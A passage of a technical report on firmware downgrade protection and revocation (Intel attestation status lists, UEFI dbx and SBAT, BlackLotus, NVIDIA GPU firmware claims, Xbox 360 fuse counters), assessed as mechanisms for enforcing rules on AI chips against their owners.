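Intel's default grace period is now a year. Its server provides "early" reference data, which reflects new fixes from about the day Intel discloses them, and "standard" data, which normally includes them 12 months later. A verifier gets the standard data unless it requests the early data. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the TDX fixes disclosed on 10 February 2026 enter the standard data on 10 February 2027. In October 2026, a verifier using the defaults would therefore still rate a machine without those fixes as up to date, eight months after the flaws became public.

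The long overlap also meant that several of Intel's signed lists were valid at the same time, and a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell them apart, as Beekman (2025) explains in *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix. A cloud company that had not updated its machines could benefit if its customer's verifier received an older list. Beekman says this mattered little when valid lists were at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to six months with the fixes of March 2024 and to 12 months with those of November 2024. Fortanix reported the problem in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that show which list is newer. Fortanix sells a product that checks these numbers, so it had an interest in publicising the issue. But *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice posted by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's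 customer forum, confirms both the 12-month gap and the new way to look up the numbers.

### Rollback attacks and freeze attacks

The trick Beekman describes would work on a verifier without anyone downgrading a chip, because the verifier would not receive the raised minimum version. This is a form of the indefinite freeze attack, which The Update Framework lists separately from a rollback attack. An early draft of the framework's specification defines a rollback attack as tricking a device into installing software older than a version it already knew to be available.

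A device can detect a rollback by storing the highest version number it has seen. If it has recorded version 6, it can reject version 5. This does not protect against a freeze, because a device that has recorded nothing later than version 5 cannot detect that a validly signed statement naming version 5 as the latest is out of date.

An expiry date limits how long a signed statement of the minimum version remains useful. The device accepts the statement only if the signature is valid, the version is no lower than the highest the device remembers, and the expiry date has not passed. Intel's sample list was issued on 13 April 2022 and is due for replacement on 13 May, so a verifier that enforced the replacement date would reject a saved copy 30 days after issue. The publisher has to keep signing new statements even when nothing has changed, and if it stops, every device eventually holds an expired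 one. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from Sigstore, which provides signing tools for open-source software, calls these regular signatures "heartbeats". It describes them as by far the most controversial part of The Update Framework, because the threat they address is fairly narrow.

That threat matters much more when the owner wants to avoid the update. But an expiry date shows only that the publisher still endorsed a statement when signing it. It would not have solved Beekman's problem, because Intel deliberately kept the older lists valid. The verifier also needed to know which list was newest.

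Expiry also fails if the owner can set the chip's clock back. A fresh challenge doesn't need a clock. The chip generates a random number *r* and sends it to the server, which signs *r* together with the current minimum version. As with Apple's approvals, the chip would reject a saved answer because it would contain the wrong number. But a challenge needs a live connection, and if no answer arrives, the chip can't determine whether the network failed or the owner disconnected it.

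The Update Framework's early draft accepts that someone who controls a device's connection can always block its updates, but the framework can keep the failure from going unnoticed. A warning helps an ordinary user, who will want to find out what went wrong, but it doesn't help a regulator if only the owner who blocked the update sees it. For a regulator, either the chip has to stop working when it has no recent statement of the current version, or somebody other than the owner has to notice that the chip's reports have stopped. CNAS's proposed security module would stop the chip, but it would need a clock that the owner can't change or regular answers from a server to detect that a version was no longer current.

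Remembering the highest version number exposes a device to what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker raises the version numbers in the update files far above their real values, and the device then rejects every genuine update as a rollback. If the attacker uses the highest number the format allows, no later update can pass. A forged increase to a fuse counter poses the same danger, but a fast-forward attack can work even when the number is stored in ordinary rewritable memory.

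### Lost connections, mistakes and closed servers

The approaches fail in different ways:

| Approach | Without a connection | Who can change the minimum | Can a mistake be reversed? | If the server closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation approval (Apple) | Installed software still starts, but the owner can't install or update anything | The manufacturer | Yes, by permitting the version again | Devices stay on the version they have |
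| Attestation status (Intel) | The chip still runs, and a verifier can use a saved list for a while | The manufacturer publishes the levels, and each verifier decides what to accept | Yes, with a new list | Verifiers need another source of reference data |
| Expiring statement checked by the device | The device can confirm its version only until the last statement expires | Whoever holds the signing keys | Usually, with a new statement, unless the device remembers a number that is too high | The last statement expires, and the device may stop if its design requires a current one |

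Some organisations want to verify reports without depending on the manufacturer. According to Intel's orientation guide to its newer SGX attestation scheme, some customers run large networks with no internet access, and others do not want to leave decisions about trust to an outside company. The newer scheme lets them build their own verification service. Intel later said that data-centre customers had moved to it mainly because it gave them more control. Who runs the verifier matters for a governance feature, because an owner of AI chips who runs it can decide that version 5 is good enough.

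A mistake Intel made in 2025 shows the advantage of keeping the minimum version on a server. After an update in mid-May, Intel's "early" reference data required operators of some processors to install a new BIOS (the computer's start-up firmware) to get the best status, although a processor update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. In a later forum notice, Scott_R_Intel announced a correction for several processor families in early August, with others to follow. Infrastructure operators had to fetch new certificates, and customers with saved copies of the reference data had to refresh them. The error lasted nearly three months, but Intel could correct it from its own servers, whereas it could not have lowered a fuse counter that it had raised too far.

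Operators may also be unable to comply when the minimum is correct. Intel's *Encountered Error*, a support page, covers machines that still report an out-of-date status after their operators have followed the recovery procedure. Intel first advises installing the latest BIOS from the computer's manufacturer. If the manufacturer hasn't released a BIOS that meets the new minimum, the operator can't meet it either. A regulator using the same method would need a way to distinguish these operators from those refusing to update.

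On 2 April 2025, Intel also shut down the older of its SGX attestation services, which used a signature scheme called EPID. It had told customers to move to its alternatives before then and explained that many of the products that used the service were past their support period. The processors could still compute without the service, but any application that relied on its results had to find another verifier.

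If a regulator's verifier for AI chips shut down, chips that needed its approval only for a particular service would keep computing, and nothing would enforce the rule against version 5. Chips designed to stop without a recent answer from the verifier would all stop, including those whose owners had installed every update.

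## Signed revocation lists and their record on personal computers

A device needs a connection to receive a revocation list, but it can then refuse the listed software without burning fuses or contacting a server. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from personal computers. Since 2020, Microsoft and other companies have tried several times to block old signed start-up software on PCs. Some of these attempts took years and others stopped computers from starting, even though most of the owners had no objection to the protection.

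### What the list holds and when a PC checks it

Most PCs start through firmware that follows the UEFI standard. UEFI secure boot checks software against a list of accepted certificates and images, called db, and a revocation list, called dbx (the forbidden-signature database). UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, a chapter of the standard, defines several kinds of entry. One kind blocks a single image and takes 48 bytes, with 16 for an identifier of whoever added the entry and 32 for a hash of the image. Another contains a whole certificate and blocks everything signed with it. A third contains only a certificate's hash and a time from which the firmware should treat the certificate as revoked.

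The firmware checks both databases at every start, before it runs each bootloader or driver. According to a flowchart in UEFI Forum's *UEFI PQC Webinar* (2026), it first looks for the image's hash in dbx and refuses the image if the hash is there, even if the image has a valid signature. It then accepts the image if its hash is in db. Any other image needs at least one signature from a certificate that is in db and not in dbx.

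Changes to either database also need a signature. The hardware manufacturer typically holds the platform key, which authorises key exchange keys. Anyone with a key exchange key can change db and dbx, although in practice Microsoft issues the dbx updates. The UEFI Forum distributes these updates as files signed by Microsoft, and its *Access to the UEFI Revocation List Files* shows that the PC writes them in append mode, which adds entries without deleting any. An attacker therefore can't remove newer entries by replaying an old update. The PC keeps dbx in flash memory managed by its firmware, so reformatting the disk doesn't clear it.

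The list also has to be correct. *From Trust to Trouble*, by the firmware security company Binarly, reports that in 2022 the UEFI Forum added the wrong type of hash to the list for two vulnerable drivers. PCs compute a different type of hash at start-up, so the entries matched nothing and both drivers remained usable until the security company ESET noticed the error in 2023.

### Revoking an image, a key or a generation

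Suppose the AI chip maker in the running example had released versions 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, none with a location check, before version 6, and had signed all four with the same key. It could block the three old versions in three ways:

| What the list names | What the chip refuses | Entries needed | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image, by its hash | Exactly those files | Three | Little, but the list grows with every bad release |
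| The signing key | Everything signed with it, including version 6 | One | Any good software that the maker has not signed again with a new key |
| The component's generation | Every release below a minimum number | One | Older releases that somebody still needs |

On PCs, revoking a key can block a great deal of software that has nothing wrong with it. Shim is the small program that Microsoft signs so that Linux can start under secure boot. Its design document, *SBAT.md*, calls revoking Microsoft's main certificates impractical because they cover too many programs and drivers, including the firmware on add-in cards. Even the lower-level certificates generally cover a whole year's images.

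But revoking a key has two advantages over raising a minimum generation. It works on old software that never carried a generation number, and it works against someone who has stolen the key. shim's design lets a Linux vendor combine the two methods. The vendor can put its keys in separate signed files, each with its own generation number, and then retire a stolen key by raising the minimum for the file that contains it.

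### BootHole and the 32-kilobyte list

In July 2020, the security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the bootloader that starts most Linux systems. An attacker with administrator rights could use it to run unsigned code during start-up, even with secure boot on. Eclypsium reported in *There's a Hole in the Boot* (2020) that almost every signed version of GRUB2 had the flaw. PCs that ran only Windows were also exposed, because most of them accepted Linux bootloaders signed under a Microsoft certificate, and an attacker could install an old signed copy of GRUB2. Even after GRUB2 was corrected, this attack still worked on a PC until its dbx blocked the old copies.

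Linux distributions build their own copies of GRUB2, so one mistake in the shared source code had produced a large number of different files. The dbx update for the most common type of PC processor added 150 image hashes and three certificates. The hashes alone took up

150 × 48 = 7,200 bytes

and the whole update took about 10 kB of the 32 kB that a PC typically has for the list. Earlier revocations brought the total to almost 15 kB. Another event of the same size would have raised it to about 25 kB, and the one after that would not have fitted. The developers of iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network, estimate in iPXE's *Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT)* that dbx has room for only a single-digit number of revocation events, ever. A fuse counter has a limited budget too, but it spends one step however many old releases that step blocks.

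According to Oracle's *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, aka the GRUB2 BootHole*, the coordinated response involved around 100 people from 18 companies. The developers of shim expected months of further upgrades and testing, and thought some of the work might continue for years. A security notice published by Openwall (2020) warned that old installation discs would no longer start on a PC with the updated revocation list.

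The companies had reason to be careful. In February 2020, Microsoft had used dbx to block one vulnerable bootloader, from a rescue disk made by the antivirus company Kaspersky, more than six months after a fixed version came out. Eclypsium reports that the update caused errors on computers from several manufacturers and bricked some of them, and that Microsoft withdrew it. fwupd's *Plugin*, documentation for a Linux firmware updater, warns that updating a machine's revocation list before its bootloader can also brick the machine.

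### SBAT: one number in place of many hashes

After BootHole, Microsoft and the Linux developers designed Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes components by generation. Each component, such as GRUB2 or shim itself, carries a signed name and generation number *g*. The PC stores a minimum generation *m* for each named component in a variable called SbatLevel, and shim loads a component only when *g* ≥ *m*. A fuse counter uses the same comparison, *s* ≥ *c*, but SBAT has a separate minimum for each component and uses no fuses.

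Suppose ten Linux distributions have each released 15 builds of GRUB2, all of generation 1, and somebody finds a flaw in the shared code. Blocking the builds by hash would take 150 entries, the same number BootHole required. With SBAT, each distribution releases a corrected build of generation 2, and the stored policy changes from "grub,1" to "grub,2". All 150 old builds then fail the check because their generation is below the minimum, and the policy stays the same length. A complete sample policy in shim's documentation, with a minimum for shim and an extra line for one distribution, is 35 bytes.

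The extra line deals with mistakes that only one company has made. In another of shim's examples, everyone fixes a flaw and moves to generation 4, but "Vendor C" merges the fix badly and ships a build that is still vulnerable. Raising the general minimum to 5 would force every other company to re-release its bootloader needlessly. Instead, Vendor C numbers its next build 2 on a separate scale, and the policy requires at least 2 from Vendor C alone. Once a later flaw pushes the general minimum to 5, the separate line can be removed, because the new minimum also blocks Vendor C's bad build. An AI chip maker could use the same arrangement if a location check failed on only one model.

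shim's documentation also recommends raising the minimum above the last release of any product that has reached the end of its support, because nobody is looking for flaws in it any more. That would stop the product from starting under secure boot. A chip maker that followed the advice could shut down working chips just by ceasing to support them.

SBAT's main weakness is that shim does the checking, not the PC's firmware. Shims older than version 15.3 predate SBAT and ignore the stored minimums. In July 2026, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* described 11 such shims, all at version 0.9 or below and still carrying a valid Microsoft signature. One came from software made for Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. Without needing a new vulnerability, an attacker could copy an old shim onto almost any PC that accepted Microsoft's certificate for third-party software,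 then use it to load a GRUB2 build that SBAT had already revoked.

Microsoft blocked the 11 shims in June 2026, four months after ESET's report, by adding their hashes to dbx. Version numbers had greatly reduced the need for hashes, but Microsoft still had to add the hash of each old program that could not read version numbers. ESET says nobody can reliably tell how many more there are, since public records of signed shims begin only in 2017. A manufacturer that adds a version check to its chips after launch would face the same problem with all the loaders it had already signed, and would at least need a complete record of them.

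### BlackLotus: a revocation still unfinished

BlackLotus, malware that emerged in 2022, uses old copies of Microsoft's boot manager, the program that starts Windows. These copies have a known flaw but still carry a valid signature, so an attacker with administrator rights or physical access can put one on a fully updated PC and get past secure boot. Microsoft had to revoke the old boot managers, but they also start people's recovery drives, installation discs and backup systems.

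dbx also lacked space for all the boot managers that needed blocking, according to UEFI Forum's *dbx release info*. In May 2023, Microsoft therefore added only the oldest ones to dbx and blocked the rest with a signed Windows policy file. Windows enforces that file, not the firmware, and Microsoft acknowledged that other operating systems would need their own fix to keep attackers from using the old Windows files on those systems.

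Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) told customers that the May update contained the fix but left it switched off. Administrators had to update their bootable media and apply the revocations by hand. In April 2024 Microsoft gave up on listing individual boot managers and decided to revoke the 2011 certificate that had signed them all. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has kept updating, sets out the order of work:

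1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to the PC's db.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the new certificate, and update recovery drives and other bootable media to match.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to dbx, which blocks every boot manager signed with it.
4. Store a minimum security version number in the firmware.

Windows enforces the order of the changes to the PC itself, because revoking the old certificate before installing the new boot manager would leave the PC unable to start. The fourth step prepares for the next flaw. When a new boot manager starts, it compares its own security version number with the stored minimum and stops if its number is lower. Boot managers from before 2024 don't contain this check, a weakness shared by NVIDIA's self-checking Falcon firmware. Microsoft therefore had to revoke the certificate to block them, and can use version numbers only to block later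 ones.

The revocation is permanent as long as secure boot stays on. Some computers can't apply it yet. Microsoft lists problems with certain HP machines, PCs with Qualcomm firmware, VMware virtual machines and an encryption product from Symantec. Microsoft separately tells companies that it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware, and asks them to test at least one device of each type first.

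Microsoft's last phase would revoke the 2011 certificate automatically on all capable PCs, with no way to decline. The company promised at least six months' notice and had not announced a date by August 2026, so this phase can't begin before February 2027, nearly four years after the first fix. For now, a PC still accepts the old boot managers unless its administrator has opted in. Although Microsoft fully controlled the software and the signing keys, it delayed mostly to avoid locking legitimate users out of their recovery tools.

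### August 2024: a new minimum reaches the wrong machines

On 13 August 2024, a Windows security update raised the SBAT minimums on PCs. Microsoft had said that old Linux installation images might stop working, but that the change would not apply to computers set up to start either Windows or Linux. Some of these dual-boot computers received the new minimums anyway. Their installed version of shim was below the minimum, so it would not run. Linux then failed to start, with an error message that included the words "Something has gone seriously wrong".

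Windows Central's *Microsoft breaks dual-boot Windows and Linux PCs with security update* lists Debian, Ubuntu, Linux Mint, Puppy Linux and Zorin OS among the affected systems. Microsoft confirmed the problem on 22 August, according to BornCity's *Microsoft responds to Linux boot bricked by Windows August 2024 update*. None of these accounts gives the number of machines affected.

SBAT blocked an outdated shim, as its designers intended. Whoever raised the minimum chose the wrong computers to receive it because they did not know everything that was installed on them. Owners could get Linux running again without waiting for Microsoft by switching off secure boot, deleting the new SBAT policy and switching secure boot back on. On an AI chip, the same three steps would let the owner go back to version 5.

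### The certificates expire, and old files keep working

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired during 2026. Microsoft (2026) listed expiry dates of 24 June for its key exchange key, 27 June for the certificate that signs third-party software such as shim, and 19 October for the one that signs Windows boot managers. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 24 October that all of them had expired and that PCs without the 2023 replacements still started, as Microsoft had predicted.

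The vulnerable boot managers that BlackLotus uses kept working after 19 October because the firmware ignores expiry dates, but PCs that had missed the change of certificates stopped receiving new revocations. Most owners of these PCs lose protection as a result, though an owner who wanted to keep old software could only gain.

The cut-off may not be permanent. Eclypsium's *Microsoft Secure Boot certificates expire 2026* warned of a "permanent gap" for anyone who missed the deadline, and offered the company's own product for finding affected machines. Microsoft says the new certificates can still be installed in the same way as before. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports that, at a question-and-answer session on 15 July, Microsoft's engineers said a PC left on a shelf for months would still get them when it next connected to Windows Update. Administrators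 at the session complained of update settings that failed without a useful error code and of PCs that repeatedly asked for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Microsoft attributed the repeated requests to the firmware of particular devices. Some older machines need a manual update, and Microsoft cautions that manufacturers may offer the necessary firmware only for models they still support.

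### A list on a chip whose owner doesn't want it

To use a revocation list against the owner of an AI chip, the manufacturer would have to get the list onto the chip and prevent the owner from replacing it with an older one or erasing it. On PCs, delivery works reasonably well when owners cooperate, protection against older lists is only partial, and owners can erase the list by design.

The manufacturer could deliver the first list inside version 6. Recent shims contain a built-in copy of the SBAT policy, so installing the new program also installs the new minimums. A chip that accepted version 6 would then refuse version 5. But if someone later found a way around the location check in version 6, the owner would have an incentive to refuse the next list, which would be a freeze attack. shim gives the operating system a read-only copy of its current policy, but a regulator would need the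 list's version in the chip's signed attestation report.

Append mode protects dbx from replayed updates. SBAT replaces its policy instead of adding to it, and according to shim's documentation, signed timestamps prevent replay because the firmware accepts a new policy only if its timestamp is later than the stored one's. Both methods work only if every change goes through the firmware. An owner with physical access might copy the flash memory before an update and write the copy back afterwards, including the old timestamp. The chip could detect this only by comparing the list with a record kept somewhere the owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's Jetson modules already do something similar with the fuse counter for their signed table of minimum versions. With a list, an AI chip could therefore do without a separate counter for each component, but it would still need one for the list.

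Erasing the list is easy on many PCs because the designers meant the owner to be in charge. The UEFI standard allows clearing the platform key, after which the PC accepts new key exchange keys without checking a signature. If a PC won't start after the BlackLotus revocations, Microsoft tells the user to turn off secure boot and, where possible, reset its keys to the factory defaults, which returns the PC to its state before the revocation. A chip with a governance feature could not offer that reset. If a faulty list then blocked the chip's only firmware, as happened to Linux on some PCs in August 2024, the owner would have to depend on the manufacturer to repair it.

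## Vendor documents: what AI accelerators are said to do

Problems with revocation on PCs are well documented because many companies had to coordinate it in public, but there is no comparable record for data-centre AI chips. The most detailed public statements about downgrade protection on these chips are in NVIDIA's product briefs, release notes and support pages, which usually give it a sentence or two. These documents cover three generations of graphics processors (GPUs): Ampere (including the A100), Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell (B200 and GB200).

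### A security chip beside the GPU

The clearest claim is in NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for the H100 NVL, an H100 card sold for running language models. NVIDIA says that a separate security chip, the CEC, checks the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start from it. It credits the CEC with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". The CEC also handles remote attestation and can receive firmware updates through a management channel that bypasses the server's operating system.

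The passage describes a check at start-up, which is stronger than a check at installation because if an owner wrote version 5 directly into the firmware memory, the CEC would still check it the next time the card started. But the passage does not explain how the CEC detects old firmware, how often its minimum version can rise, or whether NVIDIA has ever raised it. If NVIDIA has never raised it, a card can truthfully be sold as having rollback protection and still accept every version NVIDIA has signed. Petrie relied on a similar passage when he concluded that the H100 has rollback protection.

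NVIDIA's (2022) specifications for an earlier card, the H100 PCIe, list only "Secure Boot (CEC)" as supported. Both cards have the board number P1010, so the difference is probably in the documents, not the hardware.

NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, an undated notice to customers, explains that a severe shortage of CEC chips led the company to offer six Ampere models, including the 80 GB A100, both with and without one. Cards without the CEC keep secure boot and rollback protection, which a root of trust inside the GPU provides, but lose attestation and key revocation. NVIDIA expected the remaining protections to be enough for most customers, but advised those under special regulatory requirements to check how the change affected them.

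Such a card might well refuse old firmware, but it could not prove to a regulator or anyone else which firmware it was running. Two A100s that differ only in their part number could also differ in whether they can attest at all, and a rule that named only "the A100" would cover both. Some H100s may lack the CEC too. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an unidentified contributor puts the CEC at the head of the H100's start-up chain "if present". A later reply adds that the GPU's internal security processor has its own permanent start-up code, so its firmware is checked twice.

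### Firmware that arrives with the driver

*FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the FSP, a processor inside Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The FSP starts from permanent code as soon as the GPU has power. The driver, a program on the host computer, then sends it the location of more firmware in the host's memory, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts this firmware, which checks and loads the software that manages the GPU.

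Some of the GPU's firmware therefore comes from the host at every start, and a check on the card's firmware memory does not cover it. If NVIDIA put the location check in this firmware, an owner could try installing an older driver package that contains an older version, and the GPU would need its own version check to refuse it. Linux kernel documentation describes only a signature check when this firmware loads, but it is a short guide for driver developers and could easily omit a version check that the chip performs itself.

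The older Ampere GPUs may have such a check. Driver code that Alexandre Courbot contributed to Linux gives the chip an identifier for each piece of firmware, "used to infer a fuse register to validate the signature". The code is for Ampere's Falcon processors, and NVIDIA documents version fuses for processors of the same family in its DRIVE car computers. It is a reasonable guess that the Ampere fuses hold a version counter, but they could instead record which signing keys NVIDIA has revoked. In a technical article on the H100, NVIDIA lists "firmware revocation" among the features it added during the Ampere generation and the one before it, without defining the term.

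The internal processor also controls settings that software can change without a firmware update. Linux kernel documentation gives memory error correction and confidential computing as examples. A location check built as one of these settings would need its own lock, or the owner might switch it off even on the newest firmware.

### Two updates that NVIDIA does not support undoing

NVIDIA has published at least two version floors for data-centre hardware. One is in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which covers HGX systems (server boards carrying several GPUs). Secure AI is NVIDIA's name for its confidential computing modes, which are designed to hide a customer's data and programs from whoever runs the server. For anyone using Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported".

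NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* use the same words for a network card. NVIDIA does not support downgrading a ConnectX-8 to any version before 40.45.1020, which the notes call the April release. The year is probably 2025, because NVIDIA dates ConnectX-7 release 28.47.1026 to October 2025, and the ConnectX-8 has a matching later release, 40.47.1026.

"Not supported" is ambiguous. The chip may reject the old firmware because the chip's version counter has risen, in which case no installation tool will help the owner. NVIDIA's update program may block the old version, although the chip would run it if it were installed another way. Or NVIDIA may only mean that it has not tested the downgrade and will not help if something breaks. A regulator could rely on the first of these, but not on the other two.

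In other documents, NVIDIA uses "supported" to mean "tested". *Firmware Compatible Products*, which covers NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processors, has a "Supported Version" column for versions "tested that you can upgrade from or downgrade to". In the release notes for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA (2026) lists the supported upgrade and downgrade paths under "Tested Compatibility". An operator can upgrade or downgrade between versions 1.2.2 and 1.3.0, and between 1.3.2 and either 1.3.0 or 1.3.1.

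There is no direct path from 1.3.2 back to 1.2.2, but an operator can apparently get there through 1.3.0. The direct path therefore seems to be missing because nobody tested it, not because the hardware blocks the downgrade. Release 1.3.1 updated the GPU firmware to fix a fault, yet NVIDIA still supports going from 1.3.2 to 1.3.0, which came before that fix. The GPUs presumably accept their older firmware when this happens. This is compatible with rollback protection, since the minimum need not rise with every release, but an outsider cannot infer anything about the counter from a newer release number.

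The same release notes give an example of update software refusing firmware. NVIDIA's update service may reject a recovery package for GPU firmware that fails an integrity check, before anything reaches the GPU. The GPU stays on its previous version, and its own start-up check is not involved.

The ConnectX-8 floor could have any of the three meanings. NVIDIA listed it among changes that break compatibility or end support for features, beside a new default for managing network congestion. An incompatible file format or interface would explain that placement at least as well as a raised counter would, and the notes don't describe the mechanism. NVIDIA's corresponding list for the ConnectX-7 has no downgrade floor, but it includes an ordinary compatibility change with no obvious connection to security. Firmware from October 2025 onwards no longer supports two older versions of the update tools.

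The case that the chip itself blocks downgrades is stronger for Hopper, since NVIDIA claims rollback protection for the H100 and the note sets a strict one-way limit. But the note applies only to people using Secure AI. A fuse counter, once raised, works whether or not a confidential mode is on, so it would affect every owner who had installed 1.8.0. NVIDIA may have mentioned only Secure AI users because the page is written for them.

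The floor could also come from the requirements of the confidential modes. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) gives 1.8.0 as the minimum firmware for H100s and H200s in these modes. An H100 returned to 1.7.1 would then fall below the minimum for Secure AI, even if it could still start and compute normally. NVIDIA's release notes for version 25.12.2 of its DGX H100 and H200 server firmware, which includes GPU package 1.8.1, contain no warning about downgrading, and neither does its *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.06.3*. A permanent block on all owners would deserve a warning, so the lack of one is slight evidence against a raised counter. The Hopper note establishes a minimum-version policy for Secure AI but does not show whether the chip itself blocks 1.7.1.

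The August 2025 minimum also varies by model. NVIDIA lists 96.00.D9 for the H100 and H200, 96.00.D0 for the H20 and 96.00.5E for the H800. It designed the H20 and H800 for the Chinese market under US export rules. Their lower numbers may only reflect separate release schedules, but a minimum for the H100 does not necessarily apply to them.

### Reference values and a version's status

A verifier can reject old firmware even if the chip accepts it. When a GPU attests, it reports measurements, which are hashes of the firmware it has started. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from the manufacturer. NVIDIA publishes reference values for each firmware version in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest (RIM).

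The verifier checks the signature on the GPU's report and then looks up the manifest for the version the GPU claims to run. If the hashes match, the GPU is running the version it claims. The verifier can also check whether NVIDIA still stands behind that version's manifest. For version *v*, a strict verifier would require:

measurements in the report = reference values for *v*, and status of *v* = valid

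NVIDIA's compatibility matrix has a column for RIM status and refers readers to the GPU verifier's documentation for a status called CERTHOLD. The name matches "certificate hold", which in the general standard for internet certificates is a revocation that the issuer can later lift, whereas ordinary revocation is permanent. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate behind version 5's manifest, a strict verifier would reject a chip running version 5 even though its report was genuine and every hash matched. A hold would have the same effect while NVIDIA investigated a suspected problem, and NVIDIA could then restore the version if it found none.

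Like a revocation list, this can single out one bad release but depends on fresh information. It uses no fuses. The GB200 packages come with reference files, whereas NVIDIA has begun supplying those for the ConnectX-7 through an online service and plans to stop bundling them with the firmware. A verifier that kept an old manifest and never checked its current status would continue to accept version 5 after NVIDIA had revoked it.

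A failed check must also have consequences for the chip's owner. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that programs may run on a confidential GPU only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month describe a weaker barrier. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until NVIDIA's attestation software sets a "GPU-Ready" bit or the user sets it manually.

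That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has nothing to gain by skipping a check on someone else's machine. An owner trying to avoid the location check could set the bit. The barrier also exists only in confidential mode, which the owner may leave off.

Nertney and Mandakolathur list "software rollback attacks" among the threats that confidential mode addresses on both Hopper and Blackwell. They describe signature checks and attestation in some detail but no version counter, so they may be relying on the verifier to reject old firmware. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, which an owner with physical access to the chip could attempt.

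### The published claims, side by side

| Chip or system | Component covered | Stated protection | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Ampere models without a CEC | GPU firmware | Rollback protection, but no attestation or key revocation | NVIDIA, customer notice, undated |
| H100 PCIe | GPU card | Secure boot | NVIDIA, product brief, November 2022 |
| H100 NVL | GPU firmware memory | Code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation | NVIDIA, product brief, March 2024 |
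| HGX Hopper with Secure AI | System firmware package | No support for going from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier | NVIDIA, compatibility matrix, undated |
| Hopper and Blackwell in confidential mode | GPU firmware and software | Software rollback attacks listed as a threat addressed | Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Compute and switch components | Downgrades supported between listed releases | NVIDIA, release notes, January 2026 |
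| ConnectX-8 | Network card firmware | No support for downgrading to versions before 40.45.1020 | NVIDIA, release notes, probably from October 2025 |

None of these claims can be assumed to hold for AMD's Instinct accelerators, Intel's Gaudi or Google's TPUs, which have their own firmware. AMD's version-bound keys and Intel's status lists are features of the companies' server processors, so they cannot be assumed to exist on their accelerators either. Caliptra's public specification may eventually make comparison easier, but a buyer would still need each accelerator's maker to confirm that the chip contains Caliptra and that its downgrade protection is on.

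### What a regulator would still need to know

Independent researchers have run into the same lack of detail. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says NVIDIA's system is hard to analyse because specifications are scarce, the design is proprietary and the product is complex. The researchers had to piece their account together from fragments disclosed in different places.

NVIDIA's brief does not give the number of steps in the H100's fuse counter, if the chip has one, and the published figures for DRIVE and Caliptra may not apply. This is a basic gap for governance, because a manufacturer that expected owners to keep finding ways around the location check would need to know how many times it could fix the firmware and block the earlier version.

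It is also unknown how many spare fuses the chips have. A chip already in a data centre has only the fuses it was made with, so a firmware update could add a scheme that records licences in fuses only if enough were still unused and the firmware could burn them.

It is also unclear who can raise the counter. NVIDIA's firmware might do it automatically after an update, or the server's operator might have to issue a command. On DRIVE, the company that builds the car computer has to switch the protection on. If AI servers worked the same way, two identical GPUs could have different protection depending on which company built the server.

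A regulator would also want the attestation report to include the counter's value. AMD's server processors already include their committed version in their attestation reports. NVIDIA's white paper describes checking that a GPU has the correct level of firmware, but it does not mention a minimum version like AMD's.

Host drivers may be the largest gap, because the owner normally chooses which driver to install. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how a server and its virtual machines check driver signatures, but an old driver also has a valid signature.

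## Deployed systems: game consoles

The record of game consoles helps show whether a version counter holds up against the chip's owner, which product briefs can't settle. Some console owners badly want older firmware, usually because it has a flaw that lets them run their own programs. Console makers have been trying to stop them since at least 2007, which probably makes consoles the longest field test of downgrade protection.

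Two cases stand out, Microsoft's Xbox 360 and Nintendo's Switch. Most of the public record comes from hobbyists who reverse-engineered the protections because they wanted to unlock the consoles. They describe in some detail how the protections failed, but rarely say how many consoles each failure affected.

### What the Xbox 360's fuses counted

The Xbox 360's processor has 768 fuses, arranged in 12 sets of 64. Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, published by a hobbyist project that set out to run Linux on the console, explains what each set records:

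| Fuse sets | What they record |
|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | Factory settings, including whether the console is a retail or a development model |
| 02 | Updates to the early boot software |
| 03 to 06 | A secret key unique to the console, stored twice |
| 07 to 11 | Updates to the main system software |

The console therefore has two version counters. The one for the system software has five sets of fuses, and each update burns four fuses, so it has room for

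5 × 64 ÷ 4 = 80 updates

According to Free60, Microsoft first intended to raise this counter only when an update closed a critical security hole, but then raised it with every update. Free60's *Kernel* lists 15 public software releases between January 2007 and May 2011, or about 3.4 a year. At that rate, 80 steps would last 23 years, far longer than the console stayed on sale.

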